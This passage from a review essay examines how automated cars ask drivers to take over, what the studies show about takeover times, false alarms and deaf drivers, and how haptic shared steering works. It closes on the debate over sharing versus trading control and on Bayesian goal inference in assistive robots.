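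Vibration is not always as useful as sound. In *Influence of Multi-Modal Warning Interface on Takeover Efficiency of Autonomous High-Speed Train*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2022) had 48 people, none of them professional drivers, operate a simulated train at 350 km/h. They took over after 3.01 seconds with a visual warning alone and 2.44 seconds when a beep accompanied it. The groups whose seats vibrated were not reliably faster than the group with only the visual warning. The train travels about 55 metres in the time the beep saved, which matters less than it would in a car because a train needs kilometres to stop.

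Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* that some experiments favour combining sight, sound and touch, while others favour sight with sound, and that the best combination may vary from person to person. Almost every experiment finds that a visual signal alone is a poor choice for someone who may be looking away. The choice between good combinations matters less, because they differ by a few tenths of a second, which is less than people lose by having a phone in their hand.

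### What should the request convey?

*Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) varied both the content of the request and the sense that received it. Forty people used a driving simulator in which the car drove itself at 60 mph (97 km/h) until roadworks blocked the middle lane. They had to brake, which switched off the automation, and then steer into the safer neighbouring lane as other cars approached from behind on both sides. Meanwhile, they kept doing a puzzle on the simulator's screen, picking the odd one out of four options and saying the answer aloud.

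The request came as a picture, a vibration from nine elements in the seat, or both, and it had one of three kinds of content. A plain alert was a red circle or a buzz across the middle of the seat. An instruction was a green arrow towards the safer lane or a vibration pattern for the same direction. A description of the situation was a picture of a red car closing in from behind on one side or a vibration running along that side of the seat. Each person went through all nine versions twice.

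People took over after 2.13 seconds with the picture and vibration together, compared with 2.50 seconds with the picture alone and 2.55 with vibration alone. Reaction times, measured to the first touch of the brake or movement of the wheel, were 1.38, 1.61 and 1.65 seconds respectively. Using both signals shortened takeover time by about 0.4 seconds, or 10 metres at that speed. Sight and vibration worked well together, unlike in Wang and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the puzzle kept people's eyes on the simulator's screen instead of a phone. However, no request with sound was tested for comparison.

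The content of the signal affected both how quickly people reacted and how violently they manoeuvred. People reacted fastest to the plain alert, after 1.45 seconds on average, compared with about 1.6 seconds for the other two kinds. But the plain alert to both senses also led to the most violent manoeuvres, with peak combined acceleration from braking and steering averaging 9.08 m/s², close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. The average peak was 7.60 m/s² when people received a description of the situation through the same two senses. Chu and colleagues suggest that people who know where the other car is take a little longer because they can plan the manoeuvre before they start it.

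This is a trade-off between speed and smoothness, but smoothness isn't always desirable. The Xiaomi driver might have done better to brake harder. Maximum acceleration is a fair measure of quality only when there is room for a gentle manoeuvre, and a count of collisions or near misses would have helped to show when there was. *Assessing Cognitive Workload and Driver Performance* is consistent with Chu and colleagues' result. In its experiment, adding either vibration or soft pulses of air pressure in the steering wheel to a sound worked better than sound alone, and the gentler air pulses led to smoother transitions. Wang and colleagues also believe that vibration makes people brake harder, but the test statistic they give for braking is much too small for the significance they claim.

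Instructions by vibration alone were the slowest, at 2.94 seconds. A buzz that moves to the left could mean "go left" or "danger on the left", and participants encountered both meanings in the same session. An arrow or a picture of a car is less ambiguous. Earlier experiments by Huang and others, with 24 and 21 participants, gave weak and conflicting evidence on whether to instruct or inform drivers. Chu and colleagues found no reliable difference in reaction time between the two. The better choice probably depends on whether the car can reliably identify the safe lane. An arrow may be worse than no advice if the car's sensors have just reached their limit.

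*Effects of directional takeover request interfaces on drivers' gaze behaviour during transitions*, a meta-analysis, found that takeover requests that indicate a direction guide drivers' attention towards hazards. But directional visual displays also made drivers look at the display itself more often and for longer, and drivers can't watch the lane while they do this. The effects on glances at the mirrors and the road varied with the design.

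Too much detail also slows people down. Jing and colleagues' train displays had three levels of visual warning, and the most urgent level was also the most elaborate, with the most to read. People typically needed 2.79 seconds to take over with it, compared with 1.86 and 1.65 seconds for the two simpler ones.

### How long does the driver need?

Average takeover times are a poor guide to how early a car should ask drivers to take over, because drivers take longer when they have more time. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, the mean takeover time rose from 1.14 seconds with a 3-second time budget to 3.04 seconds with a 7-second one. Measured takeover times therefore depend partly on whether drivers think they need to hurry. A short average may reflect panic rather than the careful mirror checks that can lengthen a takeover.

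Averages also obscure the slow takeovers that make up much of the problem. Takeover times are skewed, with many people near the middle and a few who take far longer. To show how much this matters, we can assume a speed of 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second), a mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds, which is close to the one Zhang and colleagues found, and a standard deviation between drivers of 1.2 seconds. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, that standard deviation ranges from 0.8 to 1.8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but it measures variation between the averages of 520 conditions, not between drivers in the same situation.

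A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has roughly the right skew. Its two parameters follow from the mean and the spread:

$$\sigma^2 = \ln\left(1 + \frac{1.2^2}{2.7^2}\right) \approx 0.180, \qquad \mu = \ln 2.7 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \approx 0.903$$

The time that 99% of drivers stay within is then

$$t_{99} = e^{\mu + 2.326\,\sigma} \approx 6.6 \text{ seconds}$$

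At 120 km/h, the average driver travels 90 metres before responding to a takeover request, and the slowest 1% travel more than about 220. A 7-second warning gives drivers 233 metres if the car holds its speed, so the slowest 1% start braking with at most about 13 metres left. Stopping then takes another 69 metres with firm braking at 8 m/s². For all but the slowest 1% to stop before the obstacle, the car would have to alert them about 290 metres, or 8.7 seconds, ahead.

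The result depends heavily on the assumed spread. If the spread is 0.8 seconds, the slowest 1% of people need more than 5.1 seconds to take control. If it is 1.8 seconds, they need more than 9.2. This difference of about four seconds is ten times the gain from adding vibration to a picture.

Experimenters have mostly used fixed time budgets, most commonly 7 seconds. In the experiment that made this budget popular, drivers had low situation awareness at 7 seconds. Recommendations in the studies that Liang and colleagues compare range from 5 to 15 seconds, largely because the experimenters tested different situations and defined success differently. Heavy traffic alone can add almost a second to the time drivers need. In one of the studies, younger drivers without a second task took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds on a crowded one.

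Liang and colleagues propose that the car should instead predict how long this driver will need in this situation and add a buffer. They describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond the predicted takeover time, then worsen when it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers who get a request far ahead of any visible problem may take it for a false alarm. The idea is sensible, but the curve is so far only qualitative and can't yet be used to determine an optimal budget. Predicting an individual's takeover time is also hard. Wu and colleagues point out that most prediction models were trained on simulator data and may not transfer to real roads.

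Sensing range also limits how much warning a car can give. A car that can recognise a stopped lorry at 200 metres can give at most 6 seconds' notice at 120 km/h, even if the driver needs more. It can give earlier notice of predictable events, such as the end of a motorway or roadworks marked on its map. For unexpected hazards, it has to gain time by slowing down while it waits for the driver.

### Warning in stages

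If short notice calls for a simple alert and longer notice allows an explanation, a designer can give the explanation first and the alert later. For example, the car tells the driver that roadworks are coming, then asks the driver to take over if it can't handle them. Researchers call the earlier signal, which prepares the driver for a request, a pre-alert. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, drivers who could predict a takeover from the traffic or a fixed schedule were about half a second faster, though this result also comes from five or fewer studies.

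Pandey tested a more modest aim than a pre-alert: keeping people informed without interrupting them. Students played the phone game Fruit Ninja in a simulated self-driving car while two small vibrating elements on the upper arm signalled what lay ahead. Separate patterns indicated an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road, each 25 seconds before the car got there. The analysis covered 134 people, some with the cues and some without. Those with the cues identified an average of 4.33 of the 5 situations, against 3.25 for those without, and looked up less often. Their game scores were not noticeably lower.

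The gain is real but smaller than it sounds. People in the cue group had spent ten minutes learning which pattern stood for which situation and had passed a recognition test. To answer correctly, they had to remember this code, which is different from knowing where the broken-down lorry is. Some patterns were also too alike. Several people confused the roadworks cue with the animal cue, and the group gave fewer correct answers about roadworks. No takeover request followed, so the experiment can't show whether the cues would improve takeovers. Looking up less often could even be a disadvantage if the driver then has to steer.

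Wang and colleagues used stages within the request itself. If the driver did nothing for two seconds, the pop-up grew larger and the red tint on the screen became stronger. They did not test a version without this step for comparison. They cite an earlier study in which graded alerts did not significantly change takeover performance but did improve people's experience. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) examines timing for a less common pair of senses, smell and hearing.

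Staging alerts makes most sense for events the car can foresee. A driver travelling at 120 km/h who learns one kilometre ahead that the lane will close has 30 seconds, enough to finish typing a sentence, put the phone away and look at the traffic. The final alert can then be as simple as a red circle and a buzz. But early warnings may turn out to be unnecessary, and people who often receive such warnings may stop looking up for them.

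### False and missed alarms

The experiments provide little evidence about false alarms. Chu and colleagues' participants received 18 takeover requests in about an hour, all of them valid. Anyone in that position learns to trust the signal and to expect the next one. Drivers on real roads may go several weeks between requests, and several of their earlier requests may have been unnecessary.

False requests to take control can outnumber genuine ones even when they are rare, because genuine requests are rarer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car really needs its driver once every 5,000 km and issues a false request once every 1,000 km. Five out of six requests are then false, so it is reasonable for a driver to look around before grabbing the wheel. If the manufacturer improves the automation so that it needs help only once every 10,000 km, but the false alarm rate stays the same, ten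 out of eleven requests are false and drivers have less reason to believe each one.

A driver who distrusts the request would at first respond late, because they would check the road, find nothing wrong, and wait. If this happens often enough, the driver can start to ignore the signal or switch it off. The louder and more insistent combinations that work best in experiments may lose their advantage sooner in a car that often uses them when nothing is wrong. The experiments by Chu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues can't test this, since it would take weeks of driving with an imperfect system.

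False alarms are also dangerous in themselves. The plain alert to two senses made people brake and swerve at more than 9 m/s² when there was an obstacle to avoid. If some drivers do the same on a clear motorway, the car behind may hit them. This is a reason to prefer gentler signals, or signals with an explanation, when it is uncertain whether the driver needs to take over.

A missed alarm is the opposite failure, in which the car reaches its limit and doesn't alert the driver. Zhang and colleagues found that people took control 0.58 seconds faster with a request than without one. The difference may be larger at Level 3, because the studies without a request were mostly about Level 2, where participants could see the problem for themselves, whereas a Level 3 driver in the middle of a film depends on the signal.

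Practice also makes laboratory results look better than they should. People were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and most experiments average over several takeovers. For a driver who has owned the car for three months and never had a takeover request, the relevant figure is the time for the first takeover.

### Drivers who cannot hear or feel the signal

A takeover request that depends on one sense excludes people who lack it. More than 430 million people worldwide have disabling hearing loss, and in a survey of 65,533 drivers of heavy vehicles that Chu and colleagues cite, 26.8% had some degree of hearing loss. Deaf people can hold driving licences throughout the United States, yet the signal combinations that do best in most experiments include sound.

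This was the reason for Chu and colleagues' experiment. Half of their participants wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise. They took over about as fast as the others, and their manoeuvres were no rougher. But with 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, and because none of the requests used sound, the earplugs blocked little that participants needed to hear. People who have been deaf for years may do better than these participants because they are used to relying on their eyes, or worse in ways that earplugs don't reproduce. Chu and colleagues want to test drivers with actual hearing loss next.

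In Wang and colleagues' results, combined visual and vibration signals failed in 8 of 28 takeovers when the driver was watching a film on a phone. This is a concern for deaf drivers, who have to rely on these two kinds of signal. The vibration has to get the driver's attention by itself, so it must be strong and unmistakable. Alternatively, the car could interrupt the film and show the request on the phone's screen, where the driver is already looking.

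People can miss vibration too. Some of Chu and colleagues' participants could hardly feel the vibrating seat, while others found it strong. A thick coat or a loss of feeling in the back and legs would make the vibration harder to feel. Chu and colleagues recommend adjusting the strength to each person and trying other places, such as the wrist or the feet. Lan tested focused ultrasound, which people can feel without touching anything, on the face and found that it worked best on the lips. For drivers who can't rely on touch, the obvious choice is to combine visual and sound signals, which worked almost as well as signals to all three senses in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

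The case for using three senses is therefore stronger than the average takeover times suggest. A third signal saves the typical driver almost no time, but it may be the second signal, or the only one, noticed by a driver who can't hear or who is wearing a winter coat with music on.

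## Can a person and a machine steer through the same controls?

A takeover request requires the driver to steer alone, often within seconds of looking up from a phone. In haptic shared control, the driver holds the wheel throughout while a motor also turns it. This is intended to avoid the need for takeover requests by keeping the driver steering.

### A spring on the steering wheel

In 2005, Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, described a simple version for a driving simulator. The computer finds the point on the road's centre line nearest to the car, moves 10 metres further along the line, and works out how to aim the front wheels at that spot. This gives the angle at which the computer would hold the steering wheel. The motor then behaves like a spring that pulls the wheel towards that angle, and it pulls harder the further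 away the driver holds it:

$$\text{guidance torque} = \text{stiffness} \times (\text{preferred angle} - \text{actual angle})$$

Suppose a driver steers around a pothole and holds the wheel 10 degrees (0.175 radians) to the left of the machine's target angle. With a stiffness of 10 newton metres (Nm) per radian, the motor pulls back with about 1.7 Nm. At the rim of a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that feels like holding up a weight of 0.9 kilograms, which a driver can manage with one hand and hardly notice. With a stiffness of 40 Nm per radian, the motor pulls back with about 7 Nm, which feels like holding up 3.7 kilograms. That is hard work, and the driver may wonder whether the car has detected something they missed.

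Few drivers hold the wheel rigidly, though. Their arms also act roughly like a spring, pulling towards the angle they want, and the wheel settles where the two torques balance:

$$\theta_{wheel} = \frac{k_{arms}\,\theta_{driver} + k_{machine}\,\theta_{machine}}{k_{arms} + k_{machine}}$$

Here each *k* is a stiffness and each *θ* an angle. If the driver's arms have a stiffness of 20 Nm per radian, a machine with a stiffness of 10 moves the wheel 3.3 of the 10 degrees towards its target angle, and a machine with a stiffness of 40 moves it 6.7 degrees. Drivers can change the outcome by tensing their muscles to stiffen their arms, or by relaxing and letting the motor steer. They can also keep adding force until the car goes where they want, which this simple balance does not include.

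The stiffness is the main component of the level of haptic authority. At zero stiffness the driver steers manually, and when the stiffness is too high for anyone to overpower, the car steers itself. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) describes a trade-off between these extremes, in which stiffer guidance helps more when it is right but is harder to overrule. The paper found that designers had mostly chosen the stiffness by trial and error.

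Griffiths and Gillespie chose a light spring of 1.2 Nm per radian, so a 10-degree disagreement produced only 0.2 Nm. They also capped the torque at 0.82 Nm, which the spring reached at about 39 degrees of disagreement. Such a cap helps the driver keep final control, because a badly wrong preferred angle would otherwise produce a very large force.

All this depends on the physical link. When software blends the two commands instead, the driver can't feel the machine's input, just as two pilots with unlinked sidesticks can't feel each other's inputs.

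### Fixtures, pedals and reins

The idea is older than its use in cars. In 1993 Rosenberg proposed virtual fixtures, computer-generated forces that restrict or guide the hand of someone controlling a robot, much as a ruler guides a pencil. The first ones were rigid walls that the operator couldn't cross. Rosenberg also tried softer surfaces, and one improved operators' performance by up to 70%, according to Abbink and colleagues. A fixture can push the hand away from a forbidden region or pull it towards a path. Griffiths and Gillespie's spring is a fixture that pulls towards a path, but its path moves as the car drives.

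Surgery mostly needs the first kind, to keep an instrument out of tissue the surgeon wants to spare. *Touching the tumor boundary* (2025), a pilot study, applies ultrasound-based fixtures to breast-conserving surgery, in which the surgeon tries to remove a tumour with as little healthy tissue as possible. Breast tissue shifts and deforms during the operation, so the computer has to keep tracking the boundary. A wall in the wrong place could be worse than none, since the surgeon would feel firm resistance where there is no boundary.

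Someone also has to define a fixture for each new task. In *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (2026), the robot instead learns fixtures from a few demonstrations.

A car's accelerator can guide the driver too. Abbink and colleagues built a haptic gas pedal that pushes back against the foot and becomes stiffer as the car gets closer to the one in front. A guided steering wheel can steer the car by itself if it is stiff enough, but a stiff enough pedal only keeps the driver from accelerating, because somebody has to press it to move the car.

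Sharing controls with a machine is often compared to riding a horse, a comparison Flemisch and colleagues proposed in 2003. The rider feels through the reins what the horse is about to do, and can let it find the path or take a firmer hold. Goodrich and colleagues turned this into two settings in a flight simulator. With "loose reins", the stick was stiff around the computer's target position, and the pilot mainly felt what the computer was doing. If the pilot kept applying firm pressure to the stick, the system switched to "tight reins", which softened the stick and left the pilot to do most of the steering.

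Authority can also change with the situation. In one of Abbink and colleagues' lane-keeping systems, the wheel became stiffer as the car approached the edge of the lane. For sudden obstacles, Della Penna and colleagues instead made the wheel *less* stiff around the angle that would take the car straight into the object. In the most urgent cases the stiffness became negative, so the wheel tended to move away from that angle on either side, and the driver had to make an effort to keep going straight. The driver chose the side, and the system then helped to complete the manoeuvre. This suits situations in which the car can detect an obstacle but has no good way to decide which side is safe. In a simulator, people crashed less often with this help and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner.

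### Letting the grip decide

If the right stiffness changes from moment to moment, the driver could set it by squeezing the wheel, but a tighter grip can mean two opposite things. Drivers tense up when a gust of wind hits and they would welcome more help, and also when the car is following the wrong lane markings and they want the guidance to stop.

In *Haptic guidance on demand*, Smisek, Mugge and colleagues (2017) tested both rules on eight European Space Agency employees. Participants turned a handle to keep a dot on a winding track, with help from a virtual spring whose stiffness ranged from 0.5 to 5 Nm per radian. Sometimes the motor pushed the handle sideways, like a gust of wind, or the guidance shifted toward a track 17 degrees to one side of the real one.

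One guidance spring weakened as people gripped harder. When the guidance was wrong, people using this spring needed about 4.8 newtons less steering force than with a fixed strong spring, and 1.8 newtons less than with a spring that stiffened. During the simulated gusts, it weakened just when people could have used its help, though they still stayed on the track better than with weak fixed guidance.

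Squeezing to weaken the guidance is therefore a plausible emergency override, and people don't have to find a button. But it would be harder on a road than in the experiment, where participants knew before each trial which of the two disturbances to expect and the track followed a regular wave. When the guidance was wrong, weak fixed guidance also kept them closer to the track than either grip rule did, so a designer who expects frequent errors might do better with a permanently light spring.

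### Fighting the wheel

People and machines push against each other even when both are steering to stay in the lane. Drivers tend to cut curves a little, so a machine that follows the centre line pulls against them in every bend. This may be why Smisek and colleagues' participants resisted the strong guidance even when it was correct. Abbink and colleagues designed their lane-keeping system to follow a path similar to the one people take through curves. Drivers using it kept to the lane better and steered less than without help, but they still resisted the wheel's forces at times.

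A lane change is a harder case because the driver and the machine have different goals. The car could switch off the guidance whenever the driver indicates, but drivers forget to indicate, and those who do indicate lose the guidance until they turn it back on. Tsoi and colleagues used the driver's force as a signal. When the driver pushed hard enough and the road allowed it, the preferred path moved to the next lane. To drivers, this felt like pushing the car over a small hill, which was lower if they had used the indicator.

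*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) examined how steering conflicts affect people's sense of control. Twenty-four drivers repeatedly overtook slower traffic in a simulator at 50 km/h, using either shared steering or traded control, in which the automation gave way once the driver applied more than 0.2 Nm. On each automated drive, the system failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning. Drivers felt less understood by the car when their steering torque and the automation's were more strongly opposed. They commented that resistance from the wheel reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance in the direction they wanted to go increased it.

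This correlation comes from a small group of people aged 23 to 36, and George and colleagues, who deliberately used basic versions of both kinds of control, treat the results as preliminary. Still, it is consistent with the spring calculation. A driver who has to apply 7 Nm to avoid a motorcyclist won't feel that they have the final say, even though they formally do.

### What the guidance improves

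Griffiths and Gillespie had 11 people follow a winding road at 24 km/h for about five minutes at a time. With guidance, people followed the centre line at least 30% more accurately. To measure how much people needed to look at the road, they blanked the screen and let people press a key for one-second glimpses. This visual demand fell by 29% with guidance. When people also had to locate a tone while driving, they responded 18 milliseconds faster with guidance.

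The reduction in glances is the more interesting result. Some improvement in the score was almost certain, because the spring pulls towards the centre line and the score measures distance from it, but the design didn't build in less need to look. Whether this makes driving safer depends on where people look instead, since they could check the mirrors or read a message.

Later gains in lane keeping vary widely. De Winter and colleagues cite a simulator experiment on a narrow road in which drivers averaged 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre without help and 7.4 with it. In another experiment, on a wider road, the distance fell from 23 centimetres to 14 or 16, depending on the kind of guidance. The first gain is only 1.3 centimetres, and although the second is larger, a car 23 centimetres from the centre of a wide lane is in no danger.

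Drivers may also offset the benefit by driving faster. In the narrow-road experiment by Melman and colleagues, participants drove at 113.3 km/h with guidance and 105.7 km/h without. A car at the higher speed carries about 15% more energy into a crash, which probably matters more than being 1.3 centimetres closer to the centre. The experimenters could prevent the increase in speed by fading out the guidance above a certain speed.

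Force can also help a person who steers several machines. In *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bernard, 2025), 20 people used a motorised arm to direct a team of simulated drones. The drones had to stay close enough to see and communicate with one another, so a program continuously calculated corrections to each drone's movement to keep the group connected. With force feedback, the operator felt these corrections as a push on the handle. Without it, the program applied them directly to the drones.

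With force feedback, people explored more of the map and found the controls more intuitive when they moved the whole group of drones at once. When they pulled selected drones towards a virtual point, they felt more effective but finished no sooner. People who steered a single drone did finish sooner with force feedback, but Bernard suspects this was because the drone then obeyed only the operator, whereas without force feedback it also followed the program's corrections. They may therefore have benefited from fewer corrections rather than from feeling them.

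### When the guidance is wrong or disappears

Abbink and others who favour shared control want people to stay involved mainly so that they can catch the machine's errors. Better lane keeping is a secondary aim. The important experiments are therefore those in which something goes wrong.

Even very light guidance can evidently do harm if it pushes the driver the wrong way. Griffiths and Gillespie placed orange cylinders, which the computer couldn't detect, on the centre line and told participants that they alone were responsible for avoiding them. Abbink and colleagues report that people hit more of these obstacles with guidance than without it. The forces were small enough for anyone to steer around a cylinder, but the spring always pulled back towards the centre line, where the cylinders stood, and people may also have started to leave the steering to it.

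Another experiment, by Mulder and Abbink in 2011, tested both working and faulty guidance and had a better outcome. According to Pandey, drivers with 1.4 seconds left before contact hit the obstacle 15.2% of the time with shared control and 21.2% when steering manually. The lower rate presumably applies to working guidance, because a machine that pulls towards the obstacle would be unlikely to help drivers avoid it.

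Guidance can also fail, as in a much-cited 2008 test by Flemisch and colleagues, in which a simulated sensor failed without warning just before a curve. People who had been steering with haptic guidance kept their cars in the lane, while everyone who had left the steering to the automation drove off the road. This is the clearest result in favour of sharing control. The reason seems to be that the first group already had their hands on the wheel and only had to push a little harder, whereas the second group had to notice that the car was going straight on, work out why, and start steering before the bend.

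The test also covers only one worst-case situation. De Winter objects that a complete sensor failure right before a curve, with a driver who doesn't know they need to watch the road, would be very rare. That is a fair objection to using the test to estimate how many crashes shared control would prevent, but it doesn't change the test's result on who recovers faster.

Guidance with low stiffness is easier to replace if it disappears and easier to overcome if it is wrong. But a designer who makes the stiffness very low gives up much of the help the guidance was meant to provide.

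### Months and years of use

Experiments lasting about an hour can't show whether drivers stay attentive once they are used to the guidance. Abbink and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that there was little evidence on trust, overreliance and skill retention, and that they only expected shared control to do better than automation on these points. More than ten years later, Petermeijer, who also contributed to the 2022 debate, still found little evidence that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally engaged.

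It is also unclear how guided steering affects drivers' skill, and nobody in the debate had data to settle the question. Someone who steers with guidance every day gets more practice than someone who lets the car drive, but at a different task from ordinary steering. Research on motor learning has found that physical guidance often doesn't help people learn a movement and may even hinder them, perhaps because they come to rely on it. De Winter points out that drivers who alternate between guided and ordinary cars also have to get used to a different feel each time, and that the long-term effects could be worse than those of traded control.

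The result may depend on whether the guidance fades. Smisek and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned and retained a task better when the forces gradually weakened. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) uses haptic shared control for teaching, with 48 participants in a racing simulator. Unlike a coaching system, which is meant to become unnecessary, a lane-keeping system applies the same force even after years of use.

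Basic haptic shared control is already on sale as lane-keeping assistance that applies torque to the steering wheel, but the results have been mixed. In a survey by Kidd and colleagues, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because they found it uncomfortable. A study of Volvo's Pilot Assist found that drivers had a higher workload than when driving manually. Volvo also has to use status lights and warnings to keep drivers' hands on the wheel, which suggests that feeling the forces isn't enough to keep people involved.

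### The debate over sharing or trading

Abbink and de Winter debated this question in front of students for ten years, deliberately taking opposing sides, before publishing the debate in 2022 with Petermeijer as the third author.

Abbink argues that as long as the law and the manufacturer hold the driver responsible for the automation's errors, the driver must be able to correct them, and thinks that supervising from the outside is the wrong way to do it. In Abbink's view, the familiar problems of automation, such as lost awareness and overreliance, come from the decision to trade control. The automation could instead send its commands to the wheel as forces. The driver would then feel its limits every day and learn when to expect trouble. The driver could also correct the automation without switching it off, and it could learn from the corrections.

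Abbink answers the objection that traded control works in aircraft by pointing out that airlines select and train their pilots, put two in each cockpit, and give them procedures and air traffic control. Drivers have none of these advantages, and they usually have far less time to respond. Abbink accepts traded control once the automation is reliable enough for the manufacturer to take responsibility while it is active.

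De Winter answers that shared control keeps the least reliable part of the system, the human driver. Around 1.35 million people die on the roads each year, mostly because of ordinary human mistakes such as distraction or running a red light. Shared control improves lane keeping and car following only slightly, and a machine already does both better alone, so greater accuracy in these tasks is not a reason to keep a human in the loop.

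Shared control also has the problems of automation, according to de Winter. Drivers speed up, and they may switch the system off because it pulls against them. They can also lose track of whether it is on, because they feel almost no force when they follow the system's preferred path. De Winter is also unconvinced by the comparison with a horse, since riding takes considerable skill and injures many people.

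De Winter's strongest evidence comes from a simulator experiment on emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues. The car either steered by itself with the driver's wheel disconnected, or shared the steering with the driver, giving strong or weak guidance. The experimenters programmed some failures, including one in which the automation steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter assumed that the automation acts correctly in 99% of emergencies and steers into traffic in the other 1%. Under that assumption, 1,000 emergencies would result in 10 collisions with the automation alone, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

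The difference between 10 and 228 comes from people who resisted or didn't follow correct guidance. But the calculation depends on how often the machine is wrong, and the 1% is an assumption. De Winter adds that the automation would cause fewer crashes even if it failed a quarter of the time, which would mean 250 collisions in 1,000 emergencies. The figures imply that this is also true of strong guidance only if drivers crashed in more than four out of five cases in which it steered them into traffic. Guidance that strong is a poor test of whether people can catch errors, because they mostly couldn't overpower it.

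Abbink would also exclude the whole example, because automatic emergency braking and steering act in the last second, when a person is too slow, and nobody relies on them for ordinary driving. De Winter calls this moving the goalposts, since these systems are traded control and they save lives. Both points seem right. Emergency systems are a good reason to let machines take over in the final second, but they provide little evidence about who should steer before then.

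Petermeijer criticises both sides. Abbink says little about how annoying it is to fight the wheel, and De Winter's appeal to human error is weaker than it looks. The law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so nearly every crash will be attributed to them in the statistics, whatever the machine could have done.

### The few direct comparisons

Most experiments on shared control compare it with manual driving, and most takeover experiments use only traded control. *SAE Level-3 Automation* (van Dintel, Petermeijer and de Vries, 2021) is one of the few studies that compare shared and traded control directly. *Highly Automated Driving* (van Dintel, 2019), a thesis supervised by Abbink and Petermeijer, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

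Thirty people played Angry Birds in a moving simulator while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. Every minute or two a stationary vehicle appeared ahead, and a beep and a flashing icon signaled them to take over, with 5 or 7 seconds left to change lanes. In one version, the automation disengaged completely when the driver intervened. In the other, it stayed on at reduced strength and helped with the lane change.

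Drivers responded about equally fast in both versions, after roughly 2 seconds with the short time budget and 2.6 seconds with the long one. This makes sense because the versions differed only after the driver had intervened. With shared control, drivers steered more consistently and less sharply, and they reached a collision-free course sooner, but they passed closer to the stationary vehicle.

Van Dintel traces this to the machine's planned lane change, which always took 4 seconds. A driver with a 5-second time budget who took over after 2 seconds had only 3 left, so the machine was still guiding the lane change as the car passed the obstacle. The opposing forces were greater in these urgent cases. So the guidance that made the steering smoother also resisted drivers when they needed to turn more sharply, as the driver of the Xiaomi SU7 may have needed to.

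There were four collisions in 300 takeovers with traded control and one in 300 with shared control. If the two were equally safe, five collisions would still split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because a logging error gave 45 of the traded takeovers a time budget of 5 seconds instead of 7. Van Dintel also replaced the measurements from each collision with the average of that person's other takeovers, so the figures on steering and clearance leave out the worst cases.

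The experiment supports the limited conclusion that some help after a takeover can make steering steadier if the machine adapts its plan to the time left. It doesn't test Abbink's larger claim. In both versions, people had been playing a game with their hands off the wheel, so neither could show whether sharing the steering throughout would have kept them more alert.

Petermeijer and colleagues came closer to this on a test track, where they used the same steering program for traded and shared control. The program steered the car uncomfortably close to a parked one. With traded control, drivers took over, which turned the automation off. With shared control, they steered further out and felt the wheel pull against them. The drivers preferred shared control, though neither experience is pleasant.

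### How complicated is the road?

The three authors end the debate with a compromise that depends on how complicated the surroundings are. On a quiet motorway, the car can usually recognise its limits early and give the driver plenty of time, so trading control works well. In moderately complicated traffic, the car may fail without warning, but under shared control the driver is already steering and can correct it at once. In a crowded city centre, they expect even shared control to be more trouble than it is worth, so the driver should steer alone.

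The curves they draw to illustrate this are hypothetical, and the boundaries have already moved since 2022 and will keep moving as the automation improves. Waymo's driverless taxis now operate in busy cities, where the compromise would have had people steering manually. Meanwhile, Mercedes and BMW have retreated from Level 3, which keeps their drivers in the supervising role that worries Abbink. How to divide control therefore depends not only on complexity but also on whether the particular car can detect that it is reaching its limit, and how early.

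Drivers on city streets also can't know in advance how much time they will have to react. Petermeijer therefore recommends shared control there, or traded control with the driver's hands kept near the wheel. The second option gives up most of the comfort of automation and still relies on the driver to notice the error, so shared control seems better if the steering forces are light enough for the driver to overcome.

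A car could also combine the two, guiding the driver gently in ordinary driving and steering automatically in an emergency. But then the machine has to take control from a driver who is holding the wheel. In another experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the wheel stayed connected during automatic emergency steering, and participants were often unwilling to let go.

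## How should a machine combine a person's uncertain commands with its own plan?

Many operators have much poorer controls than a steering wheel, which lets a driver show the car at every moment which way to go. A wheelchair user may have to move a seven-joint robot arm with a two-axis joystick, switching modes to go up instead of sideways. Powered hand prostheses on the market usually read only one or two electrodes on the forearm, according to *Autonomous slip control inspired by human physiology for improved shared control strategy*, so wearers have to tense several muscles together or vary the speed of a contraction to choose a grip. Electrodes on the scalp pick up brain activity so faintly that the decoded command is often wrong. The machine therefore has to estimate what the person is trying to do and add its own commands, an approach roboticists usually call shared autonomy.

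### Guessing the goal

Suppose a robot arm stands in front of two cups and the operator nudges the joystick to the left. The nudge is evidence for the left cup, but weak evidence, since people also overshoot or steer around things. Bayes' rule determines how much it should change the estimate:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{command}) \;\propto\; P(\text{command} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

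With two possible goals, the machine can combine the evidence by multiplying the odds. Before the operator's nudge, both cups are equally likely to be the goal, so the odds are 1 to 1. If people make such a nudge three times as often when they want the left cup, the odds for that cup become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The speech recogniser then transcribes something the operator says as "left". If that result is eight times as likely when the operator wants the left cup, the odds rise to 24 to 1, or 96%.

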